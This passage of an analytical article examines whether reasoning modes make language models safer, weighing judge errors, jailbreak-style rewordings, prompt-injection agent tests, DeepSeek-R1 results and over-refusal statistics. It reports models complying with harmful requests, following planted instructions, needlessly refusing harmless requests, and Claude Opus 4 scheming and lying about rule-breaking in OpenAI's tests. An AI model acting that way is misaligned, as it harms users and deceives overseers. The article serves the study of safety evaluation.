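$$\hat p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, the thinking mode's corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. The instruct mode's is (0.108 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), which is also 10%, so the false gap disappears.

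To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of answers from each mode separately. If the tester pooled the two modes and used the average false-positive rate of 3.5% for both, the corrected rates would be 11.6% and 8.4%, and the false gap would grow from 2.7 points to 3.1. Using error rates from another test carries the same risk, because a judge that is accurate on short refusals may be less accurate on long ones.

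The correction also adds uncertainty. If each mode's false-positive rate is estimated from 200 answers that people have confirmed as safe, the error in those two rates alone gives the corrected gap a standard error of 1.9 points, which is too large to distinguish a gap of 2.7 points from zero. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 3,000 such answers per mode. Errors in the sensitivity matter less here because only a tenth of the answers are unsafe.

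A better use of the same effort is to have people read every answer the judge labelled unsafe and a random sample of the rest. Suppose each mode in the example gave 1,000 answers. The judge would flag 135 from the thinking mode and 108 from the instruct mode, and reading all of them would remove the false positives. Reading 300 unflagged answers from each mode would show roughly how many unsafe ones the judge missed. People would read 843 of the 2,000 answers in total, and the remaining judge error would add a standard error of only about 0.6 points to the gap.

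Human labels have errors too, especially in borderline cases, so labellers need a written rule for what counts as unsafe. They also shouldn't know which mode produced an answer. Hiding the mode is easy for final answers but impossible when they also judge the trace.

### The wording of the requests

Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including slang, appeals to authority, translations and ciphers. SORRY-Bench's judge scored the responses. With the original wording, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fulfilled 37.1% of requests without thinking and 58.6% with it. With the most effective style for each mode, the rates were 92.6% and 98.0%, so the gap shrank from 21.5 points to 5.4. Both rates were so close to 100% that a large gap was no longer possible.

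Ciphers had the opposite effect. With thinking on, the same model fulfilled only 0.9% of the requests in cipher, but it may have failed to decode them. A test that used only very effective or very ineffective wordings would show almost no difference between the modes, however much they differ on ordinary requests.

Wording can also change which of two models looks safer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruct model, fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 fulfilled 17.0%. When the requests were reworded in the style most effective against each model, Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 91.5% and GPT-5.5 fulfilled 26.1%.

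These styles were designed to get past a refusal, so they are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary paraphrases. To measure that effect, a tester needs repeated answers to both the original and the new wordings. Suppose a model complies with a request 30% of the time however it is phrased. With four answers per wording, the difference between two wordings' observed compliance rates would still have a standard deviation of 32 points. Someone who tried a dozen paraphrases with too few answers to each would find several that seemed to matter.

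In a paired comparison, wording changes the gap only if it affects the two modes differently. A paraphrase that makes both modes comply 5 points more often leaves the gap unchanged. A tester can write several versions of each request, run all of them in both modes, and treat the versions of one request as a cluster when calculating the error bar. The error bar then includes the variation due to wording, at least for the kinds of wording the tester thought of.

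### The choice of test

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* tested whether scaffolds, the software that breaks up tasks or adds review steps around a model, affect safety scores. Its author registered the predictions in advance and collected 62,808 results from six large models, using four safety tests and four ways of deploying each model. The models' safety ranking reversed from one test to another.

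The choice of test explained 19.3% of the variance in the results, and the scaffold explained 0.4%. Much of the 19.3% may only reflect some tests being harder than others, which wouldn't affect a comparison of two models on the same test. The reversed rankings are more relevant to a gap between models. The author concludes that no overall safety score could be reliable, because the estimated reliability of a combined score was zero on a scale from 0 to 1. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.75, so the data are also compatible with a fairly reliable score.

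Question format had a large effect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, five models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time when the questions were multiple-choice and 99.2% when they were open-ended. The gap between the best and worst model fell from 8.4 points to less than 2.5. On two control tests of knowledge, scores stayed level or fell with open-ended questions, which is evidence against the explanation that open-ended scoring was just more lenient.

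Averages over several models hid some of the largest effects. One scaffold, which divided each task among several calls to the model and combined the results, barely changed the average score of all six models on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The study didn't compare thinking with instruct modes, and three of its four tests were multiple-choice, unlike most tests of harmful requests. The author built the test software with help from Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked safest, but reports that the conclusions hold without that model. The results show that the choice of test can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens when two models differ only in whether they think.

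The OLMo 3 models are an example closer to that case. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Think model's safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Latif and colleagues found that the same training stage raised the model's unsafe rate by 3.3 points on SORRY-Bench and 4.4 on AILuminate. The two teams used different prompts and settings, so a change of a few points in one team's safety score can't be used to predict even whether the other's will rise or fall.

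The gap between Think and Instruct, by contrast, was similar on both of Latif and colleagues' prompt sets, at 3.7 and 5.6 points. Chance could easily produce the 1.9-point difference between them, which has a standard error of about 1.6. But both sets consist of harmful requests scored by the same judge under the same settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between tests with different judges and settings.

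## Is thinking safer once the noise is counted?

In published comparisons, thinking made some models safer and others less safe, by margins far too large to be chance. For at least one model, whether thinking makes it safer or less safe seems to depend on the kind of test.

### The case that reasoning helps

In their 2024 OpenAI paper, Guan and colleagues called their method of training models to reason about safety rules deliberative alignment. Working through the rules might help a model detect a forbidden request disguised as an innocent one. Beyer and colleagues objected that the public prompt sets were too small to settle key results, but this doesn't show that the method fails.

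More support came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that reasoning models tended to do best. One jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. On this test, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without a reasoning trace.

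The report's text gives no intervals, but the team read many of the apparent failures and found that grading errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The gap to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clear.

Like OLMo Think and Instruct, these models differ in much more than whether they reason. The result is good evidence that developers can make a reasoning model robust, but weak evidence that the reasoning made it robust.

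### DeepSeek-R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, an early assessment of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, using GPT-4o as the judge. They report their main results as single rates without intervals, but they give the size of each test, so a reader can calculate unpaired intervals.

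The table converts their safety rates to unsafe rates, in percent. Changes and intervals are in percentage points, and a positive change means R1 did worse.

| Test | Prompts | V3 | R1 | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (requests that break laws or company policies) | 5,694 | 61.2 | 48.4 | −12.8 | −14.6 to −11.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 84.6 | 73.9 | −10.6 | −14.6 to −6.7 |
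| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 85.4 | 92.6 | +7.2 | +2.8 to +11.6 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 17.8 | 50.4 | +32.6 | +27.1 to +38.1 |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 34.3 | 40.2 | +6.0 | −2.5 to +14.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −1.9 to +1.9 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 250 | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 to +5.0 |

R1 was clearly safer than V3 on two tests and clearly less safe on two others. Zhou and colleagues report this split too, and conclude that R1 handles broad safety categories better but poses a more severe cybersecurity risk.

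The AirBench interval is probably too narrow because the 5,694 prompts cover only 314 risk categories, and prompts in the same category may get similar answers. In the worst case, every prompt in a category would get the same label, and the test would be equivalent to only 314 independent prompts. The standard error would then be 3.9 points instead of 0.9, but the 12.8-point gap would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

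The jailbreak result has a different weakness. Zhou and colleagues give R1's attack success rate as 73.9%, but a later comparison of its traces and answers gives a safety rate of 33.2% on the same test, which implies an attack success rate of 66.8%. The two figures may reflect different grading criteria, but the 7-point discrepancy is two-thirds as large as the gap between R1 and V3.

The published rates are not enough to tell whether the gap between the models on prompt injection is statistically significant. An unpaired test puts the gap at 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But both models faced the same 251 attacks, and Wang's rule for paired comparisons would put the gap at almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance. Checking whether it passes that threshold would require the labels for individual prompts.

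Results for a third model in the assessment suggest that training matters more than thinking. OpenAI's o3-mini also reasons before it answers, but it was unsafe on only 29.9% of the AirBench prompts and 19.1% of the cyberattack prompts. On both tests, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, differ more than R1 and V3 do.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama 3.3 with a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason like R1. They describe the reasoning version as consistently less safe. It had the higher unsafe rate on all four tests of harmful behaviour, though the 4.8-point gap on cyberattacks is within the noise of an unpaired test. But jailbreaks succeeded against it less often than against Llama (74.6% vs. 82.1%), a gap of 3.7 standard errors.

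Two models with equal unsafe rates can also differ in how much harm their answers do, because the rate counts a vague answer and a detailed plan as one failure each. In the phishing test, both DeepSeek models tried to deceive the simulated victim in every conversation, but an automated grader rated R1's skill at 2.89 and V3's at 2.17 on a scale from 0 to 5. On the AirBench prompts that both models answered unsafely, two scoring models rated R1's answers as more helpful to the person asking.

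### When a lower unsafe rate is only caution

A model can lower its unsafe rate without getting any better at recognizing harm. Suppose it complies with 20% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones. Its developer then makes it refuse a random tenth of the requests it would otherwise have answered. The unsafe rate falls to 18%, which would look like a two-point improvement on a safety test, but the over-refusal rate rises to 14.5%.

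Two of the models that Ri and colleagues tested come close to this case. With thinking on, Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with 70.6% of the harmful prompts and Qwen3-8B with 86.9%. These rates are high because the team chose difficult prompts. On harmless prompts, Olmo refused 21.2% and Qwen3 6.0%. Olmo's refusal rate was therefore about 16 points higher on harmful prompts and 15 points higher on harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would make Olmo look much safer than Qwen3, although it is hardly any better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

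To find out what thinking changes, the team sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. For each mode, they labelled a prompt a refusal if more than half of the 32 answers were refusals, and compliant otherwise. They then counted the prompts whose label differed between the modes.

Taking the majority label from 32 answers removes most of the sampling noise. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time in both modes. With one answer per mode, the labels would differ by chance in 42% of comparisons, but with 32 answers per mode, the majority labels would differ in only about 1%. Chance differences remain common only for prompts that the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply with.

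Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept their majority label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. No model lowered both its rate of unsafe answers and its rate of needless refusals. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, so they gave fewer needless refusals but more unsafe answers. GPT-OSS-20B refused more often on both harmful and harmless prompts.

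Majority labels miss smaller changes, such as a fall in a prompt's refusal rate from 90% to 60%. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted all shifts in the refusal rate, however small, and averaged their sizes. These measures supported the same conclusion, although Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

The comparison is cleaner for Qwen3-8B, which learned both to think first and to answer immediately, than for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Olmo-3-7B-Think's immediate answers are forced, so they may be a poor guide to how the separate Instruct model behaves.

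Improving both rates is also a demanding standard, because a model can become better at recognizing harm while one of the rates gets worse. This happened, for example, with RAPO, one of the later training methods that build on the idea behind deliberative alignment. RAPO rewards a model for reasoning about safety in proportion to the risk of the request. When Ri and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, the unsafe rate fell from 86.9% to 34.7% and over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 35.0%. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points on harmful prompts and by only 29 on harmless ones, so the model did get better at separating the two, but it would also refuse far more harmless requests from ordinary users.

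The same method made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. Its unsafe rate rose from 26.5% to 44.0% and its over-refusal rate from 44.9% to 67.5%. Each set has thousands of prompts, so sampling noise can't explain changes this large. The same method of training a model to reason about safety can evidently help one model and harm another.

### Planted instructions

In Jia and colleagues' agent tests, the effect of thinking on how often agents followed planted instructions depended on the model. The table gives the attack success rates in percent and the changes in percentage points.

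| Model and tasks | States | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four groups | 518 | 42 | 32 | −10 | −15 to −5 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 117 | 94 | 69 | −25 | −33 to −17 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 212 | 13 | 12 | −1 | −5 to +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 212 | 62 | 80 | +18 | +11 to +25 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 117 | 6 | 51 | +45 | +38 to +52 |

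Jia and colleagues give intervals for the share of variance fixed at reading time but not for these changes. The intervals in the table are calculated from their published rates, variance shares and numbers of reruns. Ignoring pairing makes these intervals too wide, but they also treat the states as independent, which makes them too narrow because the test combines a limited number of user tasks and planted instructions. Neither problem is likely to reverse the sign of the change for Nemotron or Gemini.

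Differences in sampling settings can't explain those two increases either. Nemotron ran with identical settings in both modes, and Gemini ran at the same temperature. Missing answers also can't explain Nemotron's increase, because the team counted a run as safe if its reasoning used up the token limit.

The Qwen3-8B result depends more on the details of the test. More than half of the drop comes from the banking tasks, where the attacker's message was written as if it came from the user. With two other wordings of the attack, thinking lowered the attack's success rate in banking by only 7 points, from 36% to 29% and from 45% to 38%. A test of 117 states is too small to establish either drop by itself, although the rate fell with all three wordings.

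Thinking therefore seems to make Qwen3-8B less likely to follow an attacker's planted instruction but more likely to comply with a harmful request from its user. Ri and colleagues found this increase in compliance on their difficult prompts. Latif and colleagues also measured an increase, of 1.7 points, though it was borderline.

One test measures whether an agent keeps to its user's task despite a planted instruction, and the other measures whether a model refuses a harmful request from its user. Reasoning may help on the first test by helping the agent remember the original task, and hurt on the second by giving the model more chances to find an innocent interpretation. Neither team tested this explanation, but a single figure for how thinking affects this model's safety would still average two opposite effects.

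### Fifty models at once

Another approach is to compare many reasoning models with many non-reasoning ones. The company Giskard does this with Phare, a multilingual safety test that Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues first ran on 17 models (*Phare*, 2025). *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)*, by Combessie (2025), reports that the second version added reasoning models and a set of jailbreaks. Its four modules now cover hallucination, bias, harmful content and jailbreaks. The hallucination module has about 6,000 private prompts and 2,800 public ones (Giskard, *Methodology*).

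Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, finds that reasoning models are not statistically safer overall. They did clearly better on some parts of the test, such as debunking false claims and avoiding harmful advice. The page doesn't give an interval, the statistical test, or the number of models in each group.

The number of models limits this comparison much more than the number of prompts. Suppose there were 25 models of each kind, and the safety scores within each group had a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the group averages would then have a standard error of 2.8 points, even if Giskard knew each model's score exactly. The averages would have to differ by about 5.5 points to reach statistical significance. "Not statistically safer" is therefore compatible with thinking models being a few points safer, or less safe, on average.

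The models also differ in age and developer. Phare finds that newer models are generally safer, and that age explains about 27% of the variation in scores. Reasoning models tend to be newer, which should make them look safer in this comparison whether or not reasoning helps. For the parts of the test where reasoning models did better, Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* suggests that changes in training recipes and alignment strategies, rather than reasoning alone, may explain the gains. When a benchmark has many parts, a few differences will also look significant by chance.

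### Claude with thinking turned off

In the 2025 exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI also ran some tests on the Claude models with thinking turned off. In one, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without revealing the answer, while the user tried to persuade it to break that rule. OpenAI reports that Sonnet 4 without thinking beat Opus 4 with thinking by a wide margin. This comparison changes both the model and the thinking setting, so it can't isolate the effect of thinking.

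OpenAI tested for scheming by putting a model under pressure to break a rule, then checking whether it did so and whether it lied about it afterwards. Opus 4 did worse with thinking than without. The team ran each of 13 simulated scenarios 100 times and averaged the rates, so the run-to-run standard error of the average is at most 1.4 points.

That precision applies only to those 13 scenarios. Suppose thinking raised the scheming rate by 40 points in one scenario and left the other twelve at zero. The average would rise by 3.1 points, with a run-to-run standard error of about half a point, so the increase would be clear for this set. But as an estimate for similar scenarios, it would be exactly one standard error from zero, because only one scenario in 13 had changed. OpenAI warns that a few outliers can dominate the average, and that the results are early and come from a limited set of scenarios.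 It found no consistent pattern in whether reasoning models schemed more or less than others.

### Which gaps are larger than the noise

The next table sorts the comparisons by whether sampling noise could explain the gap. It includes the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 results from earlier sections. "Within noise" means that the data are compatible with a gap of zero, not that the two modes are equally safe.

| | Thinking side did better | Thinking side did worse |
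|---|---|---|
| Too large for noise | Qwen3-8B and 14B on planted instructions; R1 on AirBench and jailbreaks | Nemotron and Gemini on planted instructions; R1 on cyberattacks and code misuse; Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B and OLMo 3 on harmful requests |
| Within noise | SmolLM3 on planted instructions | Qwen3-8B on harmful requests (borderline); R1 on over-refusal |
| Can't be judged from the published figures | OpenAI's reasoning models against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on jailbreaks | R1 on prompt injection; Opus 4 on scheming |

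Phare's overall comparison also belongs in the last row, but it has no clear direction. The on/off results of Ri and colleagues don't fit either column, because each model improved on one rate and got worse on the other.

Differences in training could explain the R1 and OLMo 3 gaps, but even without those two families, the top row has large effects in both directions.
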